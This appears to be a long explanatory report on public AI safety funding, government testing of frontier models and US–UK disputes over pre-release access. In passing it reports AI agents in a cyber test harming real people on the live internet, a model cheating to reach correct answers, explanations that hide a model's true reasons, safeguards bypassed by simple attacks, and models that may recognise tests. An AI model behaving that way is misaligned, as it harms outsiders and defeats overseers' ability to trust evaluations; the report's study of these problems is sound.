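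In June 2025 CIFAR chose ten projects for one-year grants of C$100,000, enough for up to two postdoctoral researchers each. Bengio leads one on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. A model may give a plausible explanation that differs from what produced its answer, and a user who reads only the explanation would not know. Other teams work on detecting foreign interference and on stopping models from memorising private information, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*.

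CIFAR then gave C$700,000 each to two larger networks, as Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* reported. One studies AI systems' bias against speakers of particular dialects, and the other helps courts deal with fake evidence made by AI. Together they received C$1.4 million of the C$2.4 million that CIFAR awarded in 2025, so most of the programme's first grant money went to work on harms that today's products can cause.

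The balance shifted a little towards alignment in February 2026, when CIFAR committed C$1 million to the Alignment Project and four Canadian teams joined it with up to C$165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). With the 2025 awards, this made C$3.4 million, about an eighth of CIFAR's C$27 million. The government's June 2026 strategy kept the institute as the main recipient of federal money for AI safety.

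### How the sums compare with company spending

These programmes are large by philanthropic standards. Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The Alignment Project started with more. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023, has a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

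No comparable total exists for what OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic spends on its own safety research. Their largest costs are probably salaries and computing power, and one experiment can serve both safety and product development. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a share of computing power, not a sum of money. Companies probably spend much more on safety than these public programmes, but nobody outside them can say how much more.

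Some of the money in the public programmes also comes from companies, since OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total.

### Does public money pay for different work?

The best evidence that governments fund safety research companies have little reason to fund comes from ARIA. Many of its theory projects use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, to find a common language for describing power grids, epidemics and software. A company is unlikely to pay for this because the work may take years and competitors could use the results for free. In 2024 Dalrymple found that very little AI safety research anywhere was aimed at quantitative guarantees.

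The Canadian and British grants for research on deployed systems also fill a gap, because companies publish little about harm from their released products. The Alignment Project has brought in people who would be unlikely to join a company's alignment team. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives affect AI systems' behaviour, including what happens when designers make a system forget things.

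Sceptics can point out that some of the other topics are similar to those companies already study. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* suggests that applicants look for ideas in lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Bengio's Canadian project and Anthropic's interpretability team are both trying to find out much the same thing, which is what really drives a model's answers. If a government pays for work a company would have done anyway, the company can spend the savings on making its models more capable.

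Some overlap is useful, though. A company that studies its own model's honesty has an interest in a reassuring answer, so a second team should repeat the work. Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, similarly argued for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches" when the company joined the Alignment Project.

UK AISI has asked applicants to another scheme, its Challenge Fund, for research that would not otherwise take place. It is hard to check whether grants achieve this, since every applicant has a reason to say that their work depends on the money. The 41 shortlisted teams that the Alignment Project turned down are a reasonable comparison. If most of them have found other funding and done the work anyway, the Alignment Project has added less research than its 60 grants paid for.

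### The case for leaving alignment to companies

Some critics would go further and leave alignment research to the companies that build frontier models. The most dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so a method that works on a small model may fail on those. Outsiders cannot retrain a closed model or examine its internal activity. A new training method improves safety only once a company adopts it, which is more likely if its own staff developed it.

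The Alignment Project is funding Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford to develop a more predictable way to train AI models, in the hope of steering them towards safer results. They plan to test it "at meaningful scale", but a grant of at most £1 million cannot pay for training a frontier model. Even if their tests succeed, only a company could find out whether the method works on its largest models.

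ARIA's cancelled award also supports the critics' view. Dalrymple had good reason to defend his programme, but he decided that £18 million of public machine learning research would add little to what companies were about to produce.

But the critics' argument applies to only part of the field, because researchers can prove a theorem, verify a firewall or study fake evidence in court without access to a frontier model's internal activity. Companies may also neglect alignment even when they have the models and the staff, as OpenAI did with Superalignment. Public money is therefore most useful for developing theory, building shared tools and studying harm after deployment, and least useful for large-scale machine learning that companies are already doing. A grant for experiments on frontier models helps only if a company also provides access.

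Slow theoretical research also needs steady funding, which governments have not reliably provided. The NSF closed its programme after two application deadlines, UK AISI cancelled its promised second round, and CIFAR's first grants lasted a year. ARIA funded its researchers for longer, but it will stop funding the programme in 2027 and has not yet decided who will maintain the open-source tools after that.

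## How government institutes test AI models

UK AISI has early access to closed frontier models, which most of the researchers it funds lack. Its staff use this access to find out what malicious users could do with a model, ideally before its public release. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, they have tested models since November 2023, mainly on hacking, chemistry and biology, and long tasks done without supervision. They also test safeguards, which have improved but still vary greatly between developers.

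### One evaluation from start to finish

The institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed its usual process, which starts with agreeing access with the company. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that staff tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November 2026, days before the launch. Companies can refuse access. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

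Staff then need a specific harm to test for. They can test whether a model can break into a well-protected company network without human help, because that question has a yes-or-no answer, but a claim like "AI might help hackers" is too vague to test.

AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone. An earlier range, The Last Ones, had about 20 machines, weak defences and a deliberately planted 32-step attack route. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026, so AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as having stronger security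 controls and no deliberately planted way in.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Testers give the model software tools, allow long runs and repeat them. For this test they also used a version with its cyber safeguards switched off, so they could measure the model's abilities separately from how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

Such permissive conditions carry their own risks. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that in 10 of 122 runs of a different cyber test in July 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet.

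The Zero Energy results, as Constantin reported them, were:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 independent runs give 95% confidence that the true success rate is above about 78%, since a model with that rate would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. The figure applies only to these test conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be a harder target.

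Testers also compare models with people. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. It grades its shorter cyber tasks by the experience they usually require, from almost none to more than ten years. In chemistry and biology, AISI found that models outperformed experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed.

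The institute also gives its findings to the company. If staff have found a way around a safeguard, the company can fix the safeguard and staff can test it again. A dangerous ability is harder to remove, because a model that programs well is usually also good at finding faults in programs. The company can instead restrict who uses the model, and the government can warn possible victims. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, ministers cited the institute's test of it in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*.

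A test result applies only to the model version that staff tested. After the first Mythos test, Anthropic gave the institute a newer version. AISI reported that this version was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges at the time.

The institute publishes some of its findings. It published its account of the GPT-6.2 Astra test, along with a technical report, on 1 December, about two weeks after the model's launch, so customers could use the model before they could read the findings. The institute also has a reason to keep its test tasks private, because a developer could train a model on published tasks and raise its score without making it more capable in general.

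The institute spent five months building the Zero Energy range. New models now solve it every time, so the institute can no longer use it to compare how well they hack. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that it had expected the range to last much longer.

### Inspect

UK AISI builds many of its evaluations with Inspect, a framework it released as open-source software in May 2024. An Inspect evaluation has three main parts. The dataset contains the problems, usually with correct answers. The solver determines how the model tackles them, for example by answering at once, reasoning first or using software tools. The scorer marks the model's answers by comparing them with the correct ones or by using another model to grade them.

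Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can find errors in computer programs. The dataset contains three short programs and the number of the faulty line in each. One solver asks the model for a line number straight away. Another also lets the model run the program in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The scorer checks the line number. In this invented example, the tester runs each problem five times:

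| Program | Correct answers without tools | Correct answers with tools |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| B | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| C | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| All attempts | 6 of 15 (40%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Programs solved at least once | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

The same model could therefore score anything from 40% to 100% on the same dataset, depending on the solver and on how the tester combines the attempts. All four percentages are valid, but they suit different purposes. An average is useful for measuring reliability. A hacker who can keep trying may need only one success, so the number of programs that the model solved at least once is a better measure of that risk.

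Because Inspect keeps the parts of an evaluation separate, another tester can rerun the evaluation on a new model or change only the solver. Inspect also logs each run, so a reviewer can check whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because a tool broke.

Other organisations have adopted the Inspect framework. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, moved to it from its own software, Vivaria. The research group Epoch AI uses Inspect to run benchmarks. Canada's Vector Institute worked with UK AISI and Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, on a public collection of ready-made Inspect tests. Companies can use Inspect without payment or permission.

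### How far open-weight models are behind

The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test to find that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out how a program operates. Eighteen of them suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally required an expert with at least ten years of security experience. Each model attempted every task five times. The second test was The Last Ones, which each model usually attempted ten times.

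To calculate a lag, the institute finds a leading closed model with a similar score and counts the months between the two release dates:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
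| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |

The earlier figure of six to ten months came from the institute's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The headline estimate that open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to seven months does not cover one of the results. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking, so DeepSeek's lag on that test must have been more than seven months. The institute regards results from its cyber ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also cannot always tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The true lag may be slightly shorter than measured, because the institute's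 staff made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance.

A lag in months is also an imperfect measure of the gap in ability, because the gap depends on how fast models are improving. The institute tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and had revised the figure to 4.7 months by February 2026. At the slower pace, a closed model with a six-month lead could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival could, and at the faster pace about 2.4 times as long.

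An attacker can try more often when each attempt costs less. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Epoch AI made its own estimate with a different index of cyber ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the leading open-weight model, the newer GLM-5.3, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The two estimates overlap, so the British result is less likely to have depended on one choice of tasks. Both estimates cover only cyber ability.

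### The persuasion experiments

A test of persuasion needs human subjects, which makes it slower and more expensive than a cyber test. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments that the AI Security Institute and several universities ran with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Participants talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and the researchers then compared their opinions with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

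Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. These increases are relative, so a model that had moved opinion by 8 points on a 100-point scale would move it by about 12 points after a 51% increase. Tailoring the argument to the individual or using a larger model made much less difference.

The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A political group could persuade more people by retraining a modest open-weight model than by paying for the largest closed one, and rules that apply only to the biggest models would not cover the retrained model.

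An important limit of the experiments was that participants had agreed to hold a conversation, whereas most voters can leave a chat when the chatbot starts arguing about a political issue such as tax.

### Shared testing between governments

According to AISI, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of AI safety institutes. For the network's first joint exercise, British, American and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. The tests covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages and the model's tendency to invent facts when answering from a given text. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents for risks including fraud, leaks of private information and hacking.

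Joint tests help institutes check whether their methods give the same results. Two governments can get different scores from the same model because one allowed more attempts or translated the questions differently, and neither would know unless they compared their tests. The network's members have very different budgets, so joint tests also let a smaller institute learn from methods it could not afford to develop. In May 2026, Britain and Australia agreed to share research findings and good practice in evaluation, according to the UK government.

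In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which was about to publish the model's weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest frontier models at hacking. One test, built at Carnegie Mellon University, used 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

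### Companies' own tests and private evaluators

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in 2026, gives a rare chance to compare how different kinds of tester assess the same model. Its weights are public, so nobody needed permission to test it. The American government centre, Anthropic, Epoch AI and the private evaluator Irregular all examined its cyber abilities within a few months.

The evaluators largely agreed that GLM-5.3 was strong at cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic staff (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. It cited a similar assessment that the American centre had published 12 days earlier. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that Irregular saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks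 but also found that it had cheated to reach some correct answers, which a score alone would not have shown.

Anthropic's study also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The result may well be right, but it also advertises Anthropic's products, and a government tester would have less reason to make the comparison. The American centre sells no models, but its mandate includes strategic competition with China, so it is not a disinterested judge of a Chinese model either.

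Companies have a great advantage over outside testers with closed models, because their staff can test a model throughout training, read its internal activity and see how people use it after release. UK AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for four days. But a company also decides which of its own results are worrying enough to delay a product, and an outside tester is more useful for checking that judgement than for finding every fault before the company does.

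METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of this risk in October 2026, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of their training or safeguards. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared to outsiders.

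UK AISI's cyber range tests show what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. METR instead examined a company's whole argument, including the evidence behind it, that its models would not cause a disaster of their own accord. This is harder to assess than the ability to attack, because a model may behave well in every test and badly elsewhere.

Private evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. In November METR published another report, commissioned by Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. METR estimated that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress on benchmarks in one year. But Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the public version (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*), so readers have to trust METR's account of what it saw.

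METR, which relies mainly on donations, was at least as frank about Anthropic as UK AISI has been about any company. This supports the idea that testers are frank because they have no model to sell, and it weakens the case that public funding is the reason.

### Where the methods came from

Government institutes adopted many of their methods from elsewhere. Security training has long used cyber ranges and the short hacking challenges that UK AISI calls capture-the-flag tasks. The non-profit group that became METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, eight months before Britain and the United States announced their institutes. METR later popularised measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and UK AISI applied this method to hacking.

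Companies developed the main danger thresholds. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber ability as "Critical" on a scale that OpenAI wrote, and UK AISI found that its own results supported the rating. OpenAI also released an open-source evaluation framework a year before UK AISI released Inspect.

Governments tested models jointly with other countries and brought in their security agencies. The NCSC's review of Zero Energy drew on knowledge of real attacks that a private evaluator might struggle to get. UK AISI has also tested rival companies' models on the same private tasks over several years, so the models can be compared. A company could do the same for its own models, but it rarely has early access to a competitor's.

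In October 2026 the institute published technical guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). Such gaps matter more now that companies use their own models to build the next ones. A model may do weeks of research inside a company before outside testers see it, so a test just before release comes too late to detect what it did there.

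### The letter of November 2026

This use of AI to build AI was central to AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned that "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times.

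Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They warned that there is "no reliable evidence" for relying on current safety techniques in much more capable systems, which leaves open whether the techniques would fail. A technique that works on today's models may fail on a model that can recognise when it is being tested, and researchers cannot test it on systems that have not yet been built.

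AISI's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains why speed makes oversight harder. If AI shortens the time between one model and the next, testers have less time to measure new abilities and developers have less time to build safeguards. As AI systems do more of the work, each generation also has more influence over the next, so an unnoticed fault could carry over. The primer also gives reasons progress might slow.

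The Zero Energy range illustrates the problem with testing, because the institute needed five months to build it and models solved it the first time they tried. The range measures hacking ability, so its results cannot show whether a model would obey its developers. The letter's statements about control rest on a wider judgement about AI research, so the directors' uncertainty is appropriate.

Some people at the companies have gone further in their warnings than the institute. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would threaten humanity's survival within ten years at more than 10%, according to AJ Bell. The directors' published warnings don't include such an estimate. Anthropic's interpretability team has doubts about its own tools, similar to the institute's doubts about safety techniques in general.

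The companies' official positions are more mixed. In July, Anthropic judged the risk from its existing models to be low, but it still paused general releases in November. OpenAI expects its planned automated researcher to help with alignment, while the British institute sees automated research as a reason to doubt that solutions will arrive in time. Both could be right, because automated researchers might improve safety techniques quickly but make models more capable even faster.

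## What government testers depend on: access, independence and legal powers

A government testing institute needs models to test, money and staff, freedom from political direction, and the right to publish its findings. UK AISI is well funded for a public body, but in September 2026 it lost early access to new American models for several weeks. The American centre, CAISSI, has agreements with the main American developers, but it has little money and no permanent head, and by August 2026 it had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

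### How Britain lost early access and got it back

Leading companies agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 to let the British institute test their models before release, but no law requires them to. In 2024 a House of Commons committee raised concerns about reports that the institute could not get access to some of the models, according to Computer Weekly. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the institute had nevertheless tested more than 30 models by October 2025. In a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister attributed the institute's early access to its reputation, calling it "very well respected by developers".

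In 2026 the US government began to decide who could see American models, and the institute's reputation could not override those decisions. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred everyone except US nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. The department lifted the ban on 30 June. Until then, Anthropic could not lawfully have shown the models to British testers, even if it had wanted to.

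On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that this had never happened before with a major model and that comparable American organisations did get access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson avoided criticising the company, saying that the institute still worked closely with industry partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the previous week.

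Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The White House did not reply to either outlet, but a senior official had told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The stated aim was to secure American computer systems before partners got the models.

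The short American review mattered to the British institute because the companies did not wait for both governments to finish before launching their models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, the same day as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the institute would not get to test the new models. Once a model is on sale, British testers can use it like any other customer, but it is too late for them to warn anyone before the launch, and they still need the company's help to get a version without safeguards. They could not even become customers for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had limited it to American organisations.

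On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position and that American developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer American stance on international safety work. The reversal came 17 days after Politico's story and 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1. In November OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the White House had only withdrawn its objection, and companies can still refuse to share their models.

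### What the dispute says about voluntary testing

Outside observers drew different lessons from the Mythos 5.1 case. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thought Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more worried about safety in general, because the British institute has more capacity than the American one.

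The October reversal weakens McBride's prediction but supports his premise, because British access returned only when officials in Washington allowed it. Newton-Rex's remedy would work against a reluctant company, but it would have helped less in September, when the main obstacle was a request from the US government. A British law could have put opposing pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, but they would then have had to choose which government to refuse.

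### The American centre, 2023–26

The American centre began in November 2023 as the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, and it announced testing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and gave it new instructions.

In April 2026, the administration hired a director for the centre and fired the appointee within days, according to ABC News. Chris Fall, an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary and a former vice-president of MITRE, took over the same month.

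Under Fall, the centre gained access to more models. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson confirmed that it had also updated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had prioritised rapid innovation.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official said the appointment had been interim from the start, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Arvind Raman became acting director while continuing to run NIST, the centre's parent agency. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but they still had not done so by early November.

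In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. ABC News did not report any explanation for the halt. By August OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre did publish assessments of two open-weight models in 2026, China's Kimi K3 (jointly with UK AISI, in July) and GLM-5.3. Halting reports on closed American models does more damage, because few people outside the companies can examine those models before release.

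The centre was given its third name, CAISSI, after Trump's September order on the words "super intelligence". By early November, its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office as well, according to two former government officials interviewed by the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried.

### Two readings of the White House tie

Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House could politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Others think closer contact with the president's staff could give the tiny office more prominence and perhaps a larger budget.

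The second view has some merit. During the summer the White House, not the centre, influenced which models companies released and to whom. Test results may have more effect if they reach the people who make those decisions. The centre also has little status to lose, since its head is only acting and already runs another organisation.

But the arrangement is informal, which makes it hard to check. Congress and the public can at least ask to see written instructions that a minister or president gives a tester. An informal conversation may leave no record, so outsiders would not know whether a report had changed because of new evidence or because of a phone call. The halt in publishing had begun by August, and in November former officials described the White House tie as recent, so the tie may not have caused the halt.

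British ministers have direct authority over their institute too. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced its new name at a security conference in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that "Security" better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. UK AISI has had more stable leadership and more money than the American centre, but it has no greater legal protection from the government of the day. The national research institutes have some formal legal protection. The Alan Turing Institute is a charity with its own trustees, but ministers still pushed it towards defence by threatening its funding.

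### Money and staff

The American centre has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, to cover all its expenses, including salaries and computing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, reports that the company's median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, one researcher would use $600,000 worth in 250 working days, so the centre's whole budget would cover AI use for about 17 such researchers, excluding their wages.

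The comparison exaggerates the centre's difficulty in one respect, because companies may let government testers use their models for free. But free use makes testers dependent in another way, because a tester that has to ask a company for more computing power during an evaluation is in much the same position as a team within that company.

Staff are harder to replace than money. UK AISI has built up its technical team despite paying less than private companies, while the American centre has lost people. The American centre's legal status may deter people from leaving well-paid jobs to join it, because the next commerce secretary could rename, redirect or close it.

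### Who decides what the public learns

The British institute publishes much more than the American centre, but it does so because the government lets it. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind had provided for Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to give a running commentary (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). When an MP asked in March about the institute's assessment of xAI's Grok, he gave the same reply and cited commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan, 2026).

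Some secrecy is reasonable, because a company may not want competitors to know that it is about to release a model, and a detailed account of a weakness could help attackers. But the rule also covers whether a company has provided a model at all, which makes it hard for Parliament to judge how well the voluntary system works. The public learned about the gap from newspapers in September.

Members of Parliament have had trouble meeting the institute. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that its July request for a meeting had not been confirmed until that week. The institute's stark November letter about AI risk came out more quickly, but the prime minister had asked for its publication, and a future prime minister could keep such a warning private.

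### Proposals in Washington and London

Governments, lawmakers and one company have put forward plans that deal with some of these weaknesses. The main ones would work as follows:

| Proposal | Who could compel access to models | What would have to become public | What stays unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House bill on the centre | Nobody, since it mainly covers legal status, money and staff | It does not address the halt in reports | Political direction, access |
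| US voluntary framework | Nobody by law, though the White House has strong informal influence | Nothing so far, including the framework itself | Open-weight models, outside scrutiny |
| Amodei's outline | The US government | This would depend on the legislation | The tester's independence |
| Britain's extra £120 million | Nobody | Details of new international standards | Access |
| Clause in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | The British government, for AI that essential services rely on | This would depend on later rules | American restrictions on sharing |
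| Commons committee's recommendations | The British government | Incident reporting would become mandatory, not necessarily public | American restrictions on sharing |

All of these proposals are affected by who appoints the institute's head. As long as CAISI is part of NIST and UK AISI is part of a British government department, the government of the day chooses who runs them. A fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity, would have given the American director hired in April some protection. A duty to publish test results within a set time would protect the findings even if a government appointed a loyalist.

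### The American plans

The House science committee voted unanimously in June for a bill to establish the American centre in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which is twice the present amount and, by the measure used above, enough to cover AI use for about 33 OpenAI researchers. Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual budgets.

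The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought the sum was too small. According to Roll Call, he proposed providing $100 million a year and removing a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported more money but did not want to endanger the bill.

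A law would make the centre harder to abolish, which should help it keep staff. But it would not by itself make the administration fill the director's post or publish test results. Obernolte is also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader draft that would establish the centre in law, set safety rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws.

The voluntary framework comes from Trump's executive order of June 2026, under which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit a release, and OpenAI executives pointed out that no voluntary framework existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees this was "not our preferred long term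 model". By mid-July, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

A company that has just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw two products may not feel free to decline a voluntary request. The US government therefore has considerable power over access, but that power comes from export controls and political pressure rather than from a law on testing. This makes it hard for companies to challenge requests that are officially voluntary, and for Congress to check whether officials treat all companies alike.

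Officials finalised the framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that it applies only to closed models, and that officials had not made clear how they would enforce it when they met technology executives to complete it. A review before release would be more useful for open-weight models, which the framework leaves out, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model if a test goes badly. There is still some logic in leaving out open-weight models, since outsiders can test them freely after release.

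Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. He calls for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but under his outline a company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

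Evaluators inside a company could watch a model during the weeks of internal use, which a test just before release misses. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the details of the rules, since a large company can afford compliance costs that might be too high for a small one. But the rules would also bind Anthropic, which left UK AISI out of the Mythos 5.1 release in the same month that Amodei called for governments to "pace the frontier".

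If Congress gave these powers to CAISI as it now stands, an office with an acting director and informal ties to the White House would help decide which companies could train their next models. The powers would let the office do far more good than it does now, but they would also make political interference far more harmful. An independent tester is therefore even more important to Amodei's plan than to the House bill.

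### The British plans

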